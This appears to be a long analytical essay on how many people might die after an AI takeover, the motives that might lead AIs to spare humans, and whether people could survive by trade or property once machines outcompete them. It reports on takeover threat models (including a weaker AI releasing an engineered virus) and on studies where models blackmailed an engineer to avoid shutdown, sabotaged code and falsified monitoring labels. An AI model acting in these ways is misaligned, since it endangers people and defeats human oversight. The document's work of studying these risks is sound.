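In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) and the discussion that followed, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt ranked three ways of sparing people by how much AIs would have to give up. AIs would give up the least by keeping only uploads, which are copies of people's minds that run on computers.

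| What the AI preserves | Main cost | Share of eventual resources |
|---|---|---|
| Earth as a living planet | More of the growth has to happen in space, probably a delay of less than a year | Probably under a billionth |
| Human bodies, in shelters | Building the shelters and moving people in, probably a delay of less than a month | Less than preserving Earth |
| Uploaded minds only | Scanning everyone's brain | Perhaps a trillionth, or less |

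Greenblatt imagines an AI that industrialises at full speed until it can build shelters for people, pauses where necessary while it moves them in, and then resumes industrialising outside. The people in the shelters would outlive the planet. A few decades later, the AI could give them a whole star, using far less than one part in 10²⁰ of its resources.

An AI that cared very little might choose the option that took the fewest resources, and if it kept only uploads, no ordinary humans would be left. Greenblatt later suggested that shelters would take fewer extra resources than it seems, because the AI would have to round people up to scan them too. He also expected that an AI that spared people would do so largely because of what they wanted, and many people regard uploading as a form of death. Both points make shelters more likely than the ranking alone suggests, but neither makes the AI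 much more likely to preserve the planet.

### Greenblatt's estimate of the death toll

Greenblatt estimated how many people would die if AIs seized effectively all power against their developers' intentions. He described the result as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. The individual percentages are unreliable, but they are useful for showing which assumptions matter most.

He began with deaths from industrial expansion. He thought it about 85 percent likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared a little or because somebody else would reward them for it. He gave a 20 percent chance that a small motive would not be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 0.68, so by his estimates the AIs would have enough motive to prevent these deaths in roughly 70 percent of takeovers.

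Two adjustments lower the risk slightly. Greenblatt saw perhaps a 30 percent chance that the AIs would care much more about people, enough to spend over a thousandth of their resources on them, which lowers the chance of failure from 20 percent to about 15. Some AIs might also not want to industrialise quickly. He ended with a 25 percent chance that industry kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. On average, about 30 percent of people would die this way. Extinction accounts for 15 points of that average, other futures in which most people die for about 7, and futures with fewer deaths for another 7.

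He then added two other causes of death.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 30% of people die on average |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not cause extinction | 5% | 25% of people die on average |
| AIs that want to kill or remake people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

If the three causes are independent, the probability that humanity avoids extinction is 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96, or about 0.78. That leaves a 22 percent chance of extinction, close to the 25 percent that Greenblatt gives. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die. Adding those 26 percentage points to the 25 brings expected deaths to about half of humanity.

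These figures overstate ordinary humans' chances of survival because he does not count people as dead if they agree to uploading, or would accept it after thinking it over. Some of the survivors he counts would therefore no longer have bodies. He does count people as dead if an AI rewires them into someone very different without their informed consent. In the comments under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he later raised his estimate of the chance that industry kills more than half of humanity to perhaps 35 percent, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25 percent.

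### A share of the universe, or a fixed price?

Greenblatt's calculation assumes that an AI which cares a little would give up a small share of whatever it has. One reader objected that a billionth of the reachable universe could be a whole galaxy with a hundred billion stars. An AI that cares a little might also give up nothing. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents would spend their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1 percent of it on apples, unless they wanted variety.

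Another reader gives the example of an AI that loses one point for every person it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it can use. It would lose 8 billion points by killing all 8 billion people, so it would never do so for one solar system. But a galaxy is worth 100 trillion points to it. If sparing humanity meant a delay that lost it even a thousandth of a galaxy, or 100 billion points, it would kill everyone despite a real aversion to killing.

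Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI gives up a small fraction of its resources even after it learns how large they are. He pointed out that people often behave like this. Even fairly committed utilitarians, who judge acts by how much total welfare they produce, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. But he conceded that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to keep the humans already using some of it. A sceptic in the same discussion thought it absurd to expect a superintelligence to share the human habit of ignoring scale.

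The concession matters more than the percentages because it means that people's survival depends less on how much an AI cares than on how it cares. In an essay from the series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the kind of caring that would help is niceness, which means giving some weight to what others want because they want it. A utilitarian with unlimited power might break up human bodies to make something that produced pleasure more efficiently, and would be no nicer in this sense than a machine whose goal was to make paperclips.

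Carlsmith imagines a group of law-abiding people who spend all their money on paperclips and stack the boxes in their gardens. Their neighbours could think of better uses for the wire, but in a liberal society they leave it alone because it isn't theirs. If an AI treated Earth as the neighbours treat those gardens, people would be safe even if the AI considered farming a waste of sunlight. Carlsmith is describing human ethics at its best and does not predict that AIs will share it.

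### Races, impatience and the takeover itself

Competition between AIs could greatly increase the resources needed to spare people. The estimate of a billionth applies to an AI, or a group of them, with no rivals. When a few days' lead could decide a conflict, an AI willing to devote only a billionth of its resources to people would not protect them. Christiano considered this the most likely way for humanity to die after a takeover. Greenblatt is fairly optimistic that AIs would reach an agreement before their industry boiled the oceans.

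Competition could also eliminate AIs' concern for people. AIs will build other AIs, and those that grab resources fastest will have the most successors, so a slight fondness for people might disappear after enough generations. Greenblatt answers that a patient AI could pursue power just as hard as its rivals and act on its kindness afterwards. That would preserve the kindness, but people on Earth would benefit only if they survived the race.

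Impatience has a similar effect even when an AI has no rival. If an AI valued resources half as much for every year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce their value to it by nearly 6 percent, and it would have to care about people a great deal to accept that delay for their sake. Greenblatt observes that such an AI would also have less reason to attempt a slow takeover and more reason to accept a deal from humans, so the most impatient AIs are less likely to end up in charge.

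He also considers whether a superintelligence might simply neglect to spare people, since human organisations hardly ever pursue cheap, very minor goals unrelated to their main work. He thinks this is unlikely for AIs that are already reorganising a whole planet's industry.

These arguments about what an AI would give up by sparing people don't apply during a takeover, when killing people might decide whether the AI wins. A small motive to spare them would not restrain it then. The danger is greater with a weaker AI, which might release an engineered virus to stop people from launching missiles, sabotaging its computers or building a competitor. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people, and the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one would gain from mass killing.

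Greenblatt takes some comfort from military coups, which usually kill few people because bloodshed provokes resistance. Readers replied that a general wants a population to rule and foreigners to trade with, whereas an AI with enough robots needs neither. That weakens the comparison, but an AI that could gain power gradually would still have reason to avoid alarming people until it had finished. Whether it would kill them afterwards depends partly on how much effort it would take to watch the survivors, which would be little for a very advanced AI.

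### Levin's all-or-nothing forecast

John Clark Levin, who responded to Greenblatt in 2026, expects superintelligence to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. Across all futures, including those with no AI takeover, he gives a 63 percent chance that it kills less than 1 percent of humanity. He gives a 29 percent chance that humans go extinct or survive only as a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, and an 8 percent chance of anything in between. If AIs take over, he expects about 89 percent of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50 percent.

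Levin's main reason is that people would fight back. If the oceans were about to boil, humans would not wait for shelters, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them to end the threat. He adds that a society's defences, such as hospitals in an epidemic or armies facing a genocidal enemy, hold deaths down until they fail, and then deaths climb steeply. He also notes that roughly half of fatal airliner accidents kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle would kill only half the passengers.

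The argument about resistance is a good one against the possibility that industry would accidentally kill a few billion people and then stop. It is weaker if the AI already controls every weapon and factory, since desperate people would then be no threat to it. The airliner comparison illustrates Levin's view but gives it little support, because engineers know the range of speeds at which aircraft crash, while nobody knows the range of motives AIs might have. His 29 percent figure also combines extinction with survival in a zoo, although these are different outcomes for anyone asking whether ordinary humans could persist.

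Levin also doubts that a rogue superintelligence would weigh so carefully what it would lose by sparing people. When today's AIs defy people, he argues, they have usually slipped into a deluded or malicious persona, and a future AI might kill people even if it lost a great deal by doing so. Greenblatt's estimate makes some allowance for this, but his argument that small motives would be enough assumes that AIs mostly act sensibly on what they want.

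### Would the concern be for actual people?

An AI could care about something like human welfare and still do things that people would hate. Soares gives the example that if he could satisfy the wishes of every fish for $5, he might do it, but he would rather spend the money on helping the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. His own values would shape his help, and the original fish would not recognise the result. He expects any trace of concern for people to mix with an AI's other tastes in the same way.

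Christiano thought most people would behave better than this towards a weaker species that could talk. They would ask the creatures what they wanted, learn that they objected to the plan, and try something else. In his view, an AI would not need a perfect theory of human wishes to avoid doing what people consider as bad as death. He did not think anybody's body would have to die if the AI spent a billionth of its resources on people, though he accepted that at a trillionth the difference between bodies and uploads would matter.

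Soares changed his view slightly. He gave somewhat more weight to the possibility that an AI would keep existing people but warp them to suit itself, and thought the argument might support a chance of at least one in a thousand. He still doubted that people would get a future they wanted. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists ways in which a small concern for humans could go wrong. An AI might grant every wish within a fixed energy budget until somebody wished for everyone's destruction. It might hold humanity to the moral opinions of the 2020s forever, or decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. The supplement also notes that conservationists might edit mosquitoes and painful parasites out of nature if they could.

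Yudkowsky and Soares make clear that these are illustrations, not forecasts. Several of them leave biological humans alive, and together they are better evidence that humanity might be unhappy if spared than that it would be killed. The nematode example is the exception, because an AI that cared about every worm would have much less reason to favour people.

Christiano also argued from the only example available, humans, who spend more than a millionth of their resources on protecting the interests of weaker creatures. Anyone confident that AIs would spend less than a trillionth must therefore think that AIs will be a million times less kind. Yudkowsky answered that human kindness grew out of many accidents of evolution, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict other people. Christiano replied that kindness is less of a fluke if many separate causes each add a little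 of it. Developers train AIs on human writing and reward them for treating people well, so AIs have plausible sources of kindness too.

How humans treat animals is only one example, and it isn't very encouraging. People spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them. Christiano would reply that people benefit substantially from meat, while a superintelligence would gain almost nothing by killing humans. Wild animals in the path of a new road are a closer comparison. Builders also gain very little from their deaths, but they rarely move the road to spare them.

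Oliver Habryka raised a different doubt in the same debate. He expects the idea of kindness to existing creatures to stop making sense to a mind as it thinks harder, much as people who stop believing in gods no longer worry about offending them. An AI might conclude that real kindness means making better beings instead of preserving existing ones. Greenblatt found it implausible that people would reach that conclusion about other people who wanted to live. Greenblatt may be right about people, but the forecast also requires that AIs not reach that conclusion.

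### Payment from third parties

An AI that does not care about people might still spare them if it expected something in return from others. It could meet aliens who valued human survival and would trade for it. More speculatively, it might act on the expectation that distant civilisations it will never meet reward AIs that behave well. For instance, humans elsewhere who had kept control of their own AIs could simulate AIs that believe they have just taken over from humans, and give resources to the ones that spare people. A real AI that could not tell whether it was in such a simulation would then have a reason to spare people too. Christiano thought people would gladly give up more than a billionth of a universe in exchange for their survival.

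Soares replies that the universe contains many things to care about, so distant benefactors might prefer to pay for something else. Even those interested in humans might be content with a scan of everyone's brain, which an AI could store using few resources and sell a billion years later. Some might want an untouched frozen copy and others a zoo. A reader of Greenblatt's notes added that scans would appeal to more kinds of buyer than a living population, so an AI unsure which buyers existed might prefer to keep scans. Humans elsewhere could pay only if some of them had succeeded in controlling their own AIs.

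Greenblatt's estimate depends heavily on this speculation. When readers pressed him, he put the chance that an AI would care enough by itself at about 35 percent, and the chance that trade would give it enough incentive at about 75 percent, provided that it took such trade seriously and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If the third parties gave the AI no incentive, the 85 percent at the start of his calculation would fall to 35. Multiplying that by his 85 percent chance that a motive suffices gives about 30 percent, so industry would kill a large share of humanity in roughly 70 percent of takeovers instead of 25.

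### Can training make an AI care about people?

Developers are trying to build concern for people into their models. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave and why. According to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'* (2026), the constitution requires Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity. Anthropic acknowledges in the document that Claude may not always live up to it.

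There is some evidence that explaining the reasons helps. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which earlier models had sometimes misbehaved badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model to advise people about their ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

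Newer models still misbehave. In July 2026 case studies described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used to monitor AIs.

Improvement that appears on one test and nowhere else is a problem for Christiano's argument. He needs AIs to have only a tiny amount of concern for people, and it would be surprising if so much training on human writing and good behaviour left none. But he needs that concern to be present everywhere. Training that works only in narrow contexts might produce an AI that is very considerate in conversation but has no concern for people when it decides where to put ten thousand power stations. Such an AI could be fairly kind on average and still lack concern in the decisions where people needed it.

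A superintelligence would also have gone through much more training than the models in these experiments. Christiano accepts that an AI trained for long enough on tasks where kindness is a serious handicap would eventually lose it. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* did not test whether the improvements it reports survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. No present experiment can show how an AI would treat people once it could redesign itself and no longer needed their approval.

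Good test results are better evidence of whether AIs will take over than of how they would treat people afterwards. Greenblatt's percentages apply only to AIs that have already seized power, and an AI trained on Anthropic's constitution would have broken the constitution's rule against disempowering humanity to do so. It might still keep the rule against killing, which is in the same sentence, just as most burglars don't want to murder anyone. But an AI whose training had failed on one of these rules would be hard to trust with the other.

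## Could people who cannot compete with machines live by trade or on their property?

People might survive among AIs that placed no value on them, as long as they had something to sell or owned property that the AIs would rent rather than take. Those who expect people to have something to sell usually rely on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything.

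### Trade with a more productive neighbour

Yudkowsky doubts that comparative advantage will protect anyone, but he illustrates the principle fairly, with two imaginary countries that make hot dogs and buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours of work to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania is slower at both, needing 10 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 10 hours to make 15 buns. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, that takes Freedonia 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Sylvania makes only hot dogs and swaps 15 of them for 30 Freedonian buns, Freedonia needs 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

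Both gain from trade because their relative productivity in the two goods differs. In the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania 1.5, so both benefit from any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog. A trading partner's higher productivity does no harm by itself. If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at making both goods, these ratios would stay the same and Sylvania could trade as before. Sylvania would even do slightly better if Freedonia grew so large that Sylvania could no longer supply all the hot dogs Freedonia wanted. Freedonia would then make some itself, giving up 2.25 buns for each, and that would set the price. At that price, the Sylvanians could stop work after about 43 hours.

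But making hot dogs also takes land, to raise the pigs. If Freedonia's machines can get a thousand times as much from a field as Sylvanian farmers can, they can offer far more rent for it. Sylvanian tenant farmers would lose their fields. Sylvanians who own fields could let them to the machines and live well, but they would be living on their property, not by trade. If nothing stops Freedonia from taking the fields, trade protects the Sylvanians only while it is worth more to Freedonia than their land. Trade saves Freedonia one hour in 26, so if Sylvania's land would save it two hours, Freedonia gains by getting rid of the Sylvanians. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans, but Native Americans' labour was not necessarily more profitable than their land.

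The textbook example also assumes that workers survive whatever they earn. Suppose that a machine needs *m* watts to do a person's job, that keeping the person alive takes *s* watts, and that a watt costs *p*. Nobody will pay the person more than the machine costs to run, so the wage is at most *p* × *m*, while survival costs *p* × *s*. The price cancels out, so the person can live by working only if *m* is at least *s*, however cheap electricity becomes. If food, heating and shelter take 2,000 watts and the machine runs on 500 (both figures are invented), the wage covers at most a quarter of what the person needs. This calculation leaves out the cost of building the machine, which would raise the maximum wage somewhat.

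Land works the same way. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. Solar panels that produced 40 watts per square metre would generate 80 kilowatts on that plot, 800 times the power a human body uses. To keep the plot, a tenant farmer would have to grow something worth more than what machines could produce with 80 kilowatts, minus the cost of the panels.

### Horses after the engine

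The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Horses were as strong as before, and there must still have been some job at which they compared least badly with tractors, but that work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. Farmers had been using roughly a quarter of American cropland to grow feed for horses and mules, and they found other uses for it.

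For most of the nineteenth century, engines made horses more valuable, because railways delivered goods that horses then hauled from the station. People who expect machines to keep raising wages rely on a similar history. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the two cases in *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, he expects that in a world with little regulation and strong protection of property, machines that substitute cheaply for people would bring wages down to the price of the machines, perhaps below what a person needs to live.

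The comparison with horses fails in some important ways. Unlike horses, people can own property, vote for subsidies and buy things, including one another's services. Villagers with land could keep trading with one another even if machines bought nothing they made. But these advantages come from property and politics, so they don't show that people could live by selling their labour to machines. The recovery of American horse numbers to about 7 million doesn't show that labour is enough to live on either, since it happened mostly because people with money to spare like riding.

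The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in the reading-group notes, hopes for something similar for people. He expects that smart machines will always complement somebody. A doctor might become mainly a friend and motivational coach, and the very rich would pay their personal staff well. This could support many people, but only if the rich customers keep their wealth and are human, or at least share the human taste for human company.

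### Scarce computing power

The best argument that people could keep working is that even a superintelligence cannot do everything at once. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin illustrate this with people and ants. An AI might do an ant's job better than the ant and still trade with it, because the AI has more valuable things to do.

*We Won't be Missed* (2025), by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, gives this idea a mathematical form. Restrepo assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power is limited at any moment but grows without end. He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, while crafts and hospitality are probably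 supplementary.

Comparative advantage might suggest that AI should take some of the bottlenecks and leave the others to people. Restrepo explains why this would not last. The AI's part would keep expanding while the human part stayed the same size, and the economy would soon have vast amounts of one and far too little of the other. To keep growing, it would have to put computers to work on both. If all work is a bottleneck, output eventually becomes

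*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the available computing power, *H* is the computing power it would take to replace everyone at the work that is hardest for computers, and *A* is what a unit of computing power produces. People are simply added to the stock of computers. A worker earns *A* times the computing power that the worker saves. If the computers needed to replace an accountant could earn $30,000 a year elsewhere, the accountant can earn $30,000.

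Wages therefore stay above zero, but they stop rising with the economy. As *Q* grows, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo estimates that a brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers perform about 10²¹, a 2023 figure that is now out of date. By these estimates, the computers of 2023 could have replaced between 1,000 and 100,000 people. Computing power would have to double 16 to 23 times to match 8 billion people, so the argument from scarcity is good for now. It is much weaker if Moravec was right that a brain performs only ten trillion operations a second, because six or seven doublings would then be enough.

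Fortune (2026) presented Restrepo's argument more optimistically, as the idea that most human work isn't important enough to automate. Restrepo does accept that much of today's work may stay with people. But in the model, people keep supplementary work because so many are available to do it that their wages are lower than the cost of the computers needed to replace them.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. Suppose that 1 percent of them moved to a zone without AGI and worked as they did before. They would produce output worth their old earnings, and the rest of the economy would lose output worth their current earnings. If the economy is already producing as much as it can, the move cannot raise total output, so their current earnings must be at least as high as their old ones.

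A zone like this is very close to an enclave, so the exception to the argument matters. Restrepo notes that the argument fails if production also needs other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. Even then, he says, total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would be higher than before. A farmer who owned her field would probably be better off, but a neighbour who rented one might not be able to stay.

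Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, are less sure that workers would gain. Restrepo compares no automation with full automation, but workers today have already benefited from partial automation and could lose from the rest. Thompson and his colleagues also doubt that workers would necessarily receive the value of what they produce if the owners of AI companies gained overwhelming political power. However, they think computing power may stay scarce for a long time, which would help workers. One analysis they cite found that, for tasks computer vision could already do, employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

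The disagreement about human company is harder to settle with a model. Restrepo assumes that enough computing power can make up for a therapist's human touch, and asks whether anyone would refuse a tireless team of the world's best therapists because it wasn't human. Thompson and colleagues answer that people watch a race because the runners are struggling, so a faster machine is no substitute. They are surely right about athletes, but few people could make a living from sport.

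### How wages could rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the years before full automation. They rank tasks by how much computation they require and let machines take over those that require the least first. Automation pushes people into the tasks that remain. If investment in machines grows quickly enough, those tasks become more valuable and wages rise. If automation outpaces investment, there are too many people for the remaining tasks. Some then have to do work that machines can also do, and from then on workers are paid only as much as it costs to use an equivalent machine.

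| Scenario | Automation | Wages in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks soon, with a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

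In the baseline AGI scenario, the economy eventually grows by 18 percent a year while wages stay flat. The model's starting values imply a wage of about 1.4 units of output (the units are arbitrary), which falls by nearly two-thirds to 0.5.

Adding a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, makes the results worse for workers. In one simulation, the resource's owners receive a tenth of all income and automation proceeds at the business-as-usual pace. Wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years workers are no longer scarce, although some tasks still require them. With the same illustrative values, the wage eventually settles at 0.14 units instead of 0.5.

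Korinek and Suh also find ways that wages could stay up. If AI speeds up technological progress enough, wages rise along with all other incomes. Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge, and enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep labour scarce even after machines could do everything. Slowing automation would help workers too, but the lost output would grow each year.

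Neither this model nor Restrepo's allows for hunger. Both treat the number of workers as fixed, so it is the same at a wage of 0.14 as at a wage of 1.4. Korinek and Suh also assume a single typical household that owns all the machines. When its wages collapse, it still receives all the income from the machines. Their model therefore shows that people who owned the machines in equal shares could lose their wages without becoming poor.

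### Jobs in late 2026

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents do at least as well as a professional on real freelance projects that clients have paid for. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 model.

The labour market has changed much less. In November 2026, American unemployment was 4.0 percent, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. It also estimates that data centres have raised construction employment 319,000 jobs above trend.

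AI may be making it harder for young people to find work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in a Stanford study published in August 2026, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than among their peers. The Banque de France found in October that French employers had cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations than in others, but it found no discernible fall in the total number of people working in the exposed occupations.

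These figures rule out an early collapse of work, but we can infer little from them about a later one. In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, wages are still rising shortly before they fall, much as the number of horses was still rising when the first cars appeared. The index also covers only work that people can do remotely on a computer, which excludes physical work such as laying bricks.

### The arithmetic of a shrinking share

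People who could no longer earn enough might live on what they own. Suppose human wealth grows by 5 percent a year and the whole economy by 30 percent, a rate somewhat below the lowest of Binder's estimates for a fully automated economy.

| Years | Human wealth (start = 1) | Economy (start = 1) | Human share, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 34% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 14 | 12% |
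| 20 | 2.7 | 190 | 1.4% |
| 30 | 4.3 | 2,620 | 0.2% |

After 20 years, people are 2.7 times richer, but their share of total wealth has fallen to 1.4 percent of what it was. They can afford more clothes and medicine than before, though perhaps not the land they need.

If rents keep pace with the economy, they rise 190-fold in the same 20 years. A family that starts by spending a tenth of its income on the land needed for its housing and food would have to spend all of its income on that land after eleven years, and would need seven times its income after twenty. Starting at a hundredth would delay this by only another eleven years. The family would then be poorer in absolute terms, unable to afford the land it needs, even though its income had risen every year.

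Rents could outpace human wealth even if landowners' share of income stays small or falls. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, put the share of world income that goes to the owners of natural resources at about 5 percent, much lower than in the distant past, and see few signs of a recovery. But the amount of land is fixed, so if landowners receive a constant 5 percent of an economy that grows 190-fold, the rent on each hectare must grow 190-fold too. Even if their share fell to half a percent, rents would rise 19-fold, still seven times as fast as human wealth in the example. Trammell and Patel expect the share to approach 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world.

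Better technology could reduce how much land people need. Machines might grow food in stacked greenhouses or make it from electricity and air, and moving industry into space could reduce demand for land on Earth. For food to be as affordable after 20 years as at the start, each meal would have to use about 72 times less land. That is not obviously impossible for a civilisation of superintelligences, but someone would have to build the greenhouses for customers whose share of the market had fallen to 1.4 percent of its former level.

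A simpler protection is to own the land. If people jointly received the rent from all the farmland on Earth, they could always use it to rent the land back. After 20 years in the example, 5 percent of the economy would be nine and a half times everything the world produces today. Trammell and Patel rightly argue that taxing natural resources would not be enough to limit inequality, but such a tax could keep everyone fed.

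### Who owns the machines?

Trammell and Patel expect property to survive automation, but they don't expect most people to own much of it. Today, owners of capital (machines, buildings and other productive assets) receive 20 to 40 percent of income in rich countries, and workers receive the rest. More capital has generally raised wages, because each extra hammer needs a worker to swing it. Once robots can swing the hammers, more capital no longer raises wages, and nearly all income goes to owners.

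About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 percent hold no shares. Among the poorer half, about half of all wealth is in real estate, usually the family home. A cheap house is poor protection because it contributes nothing to making computers or robots, and little of its price is for the land. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Homeowners still have somewhere to live, though they could lose it if a tax on the land rises with the land's value.

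Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. The highest recorded figure for incomes in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could raise the coefficient to about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns, and higher if the rich saved more and earned higher returns. Poor countries would also lose their best means of catching up, which has been importing machines for workers who had too few.

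They recommend heavy, progressive taxes on capital, but such taxes need international agreement because owners can invest elsewhere. If capital earned 5 percent a year and its owners put all new investment in the country with the lower tax, that country would have twice as much capital as its rival in about a decade. At a 100 percent return, it would take a year.

### Will the law protect owners who have no power?

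Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks people should worry less about robots' values and more about whether robots and people share a legal system. In *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson (2009) compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country in which to retire. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they look for a country whose people respect property. In a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's article of the same title, he adds that if the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they apply to people, human "retirement income" should buy a comfortable place in a vast, rich universe.

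The argument rests largely on humans and robots sharing the same law. If robots relied on property rights to deal with one another, confiscating human property might make every robot wonder whether its own was safe. Any robot that wanted to rob people would then have to fear the other robots.

Robots would lack two reasons that people have to protect owners who cannot protect themselves. The first is shared experience. Judges who guard a child's inheritance from adults who would like to spend it were once children themselves, and most expect to grow old. The second is that pensioners vote in large numbers, which helps them keep their savings when nobody needs their labour any more.

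The history of common land in England is less encouraging. Between 1604 and 1914, Parliament passed more than 5,000 acts enclosing common land, covering about a fifth of the country. Many villagers had customary rights to graze animals or gather fuel there. In exchange for these rights, some received small plots and others received nothing. Most villagers could not vote, and landowners dominated Parliament. Enclosure did not make the landowners' own titles any less secure, which suggests that a group that writes the laws can still use them to dispossess others, even when the laws cover everyone.

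Owners can also lose everything while they are still economically useful. In 1972 Uganda's ruler, Idi Amin, gave tens of thousands of Asian residents 90 days to leave. They ran much of the country's commerce, and the economy suffered badly without them. Later governments returned some of the seized property, partly because they wanted the owners and their investment back. People who had nothing to offer a machine economy could not count on having their property returned for that reason.

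These cases suggest that property is safe when its owners have power or when powerful people can imagine being in their position. The fear of setting a precedent, which Hanson describes, may also protect owners, but only if the strong cannot easily tell their own property from that of the weak, and robots could tell whether an owner was human.

### Leaks and aristocrats

Humans' share of capital could also shrink without confiscation. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, supposes that people enter the age of AI peacefully and owning all the capital. He still expects their share to fall rapidly, because new wealth mostly goes to whoever builds the new industries. Existing owners can't buy a share of every new venture in advance, since index funds hold today's large companies and no fund holds every start-up. Investors also can't judge exactly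 what a new venture is worth, so they leave some of the gains to its founders. If the founders are AIs that can own things, those gains go to AIs instead of humans and begin to compound.

Millidge argues that even a leak of 1 percent would eventually dilute the original owners almost completely. How long this takes depends heavily on the size of the leak. Suppose that each time the owners' capital doubles, they keep a fraction *c* of the new wealth and lose the rest. Their holdings grow by a factor of 1 + *c* while the economy grows by a factor of 2, so after *n* doublings their share is ((1 + *c*)/2)ⁿ.

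| Share of new wealth that owners keep | Human share after 10 doublings | After 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 90% | 60% | 36% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.3% |

If 1 percent of new value went to someone other than existing owners, people would still own nine-tenths of the economy after it had grown a millionfold. Millidge thinks existing owners today probably keep less than half of new value. At that rate, he is right that they would soon own almost nothing.

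*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* uses the landed aristocracy as its historical example. When the industrial revolution began, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the political system, so they were ideally placed to own the factories too. Within 100 to 200 years they had become minor figures, even in countries that had no violent revolution. Some readers replied that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average. Others answered that this counts only the families who kept their titles. They quoted an estimate that eighteenth-century Europe had 3 to 4 million nobles, and most of those nobles' descendants don't live on land rents.

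Both sides have a point, because the aristocrats lost influence much faster than they lost comfort. Millidge thinks being a minor rich person today is probably better than being a powerful lord several centuries ago, and he expects most people to become richer as AIs overtake them. He is less sure about the long run, when AIs might make energy too expensive for people.

The comparison also assumes that AIs would behave like industrialists. A landowner could not own the inventor who rented his mill, so the inventor kept the profits. Christiano argues in *Machine intelligence and capital* that machines are different, because whoever builds them can own and control them along with whatever they produce. Trammell and Patel likewise expect fewer new fortunes to displace old ones when the entrepreneurs are themselves capital. If they are right, the leak could be small, and the main danger for ordinary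 people would come from richer humans.

So the dispute depends largely on whether AIs work faithfully for their owners. One of Millidge's readers pointed out that aristocrats would have kept their position if a matching share of industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching them. People with well-aligned AIs would have such servants. Without well-aligned AIs, people would own companies whose managers were cleverer and faster than any shareholder and understood the business far better. Another reader doubted that ownership would help much even then, since people accept bad deals and a persuasive AI could get them to sign away their shares legally.

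## Could economies and governments stop serving people without any attack?

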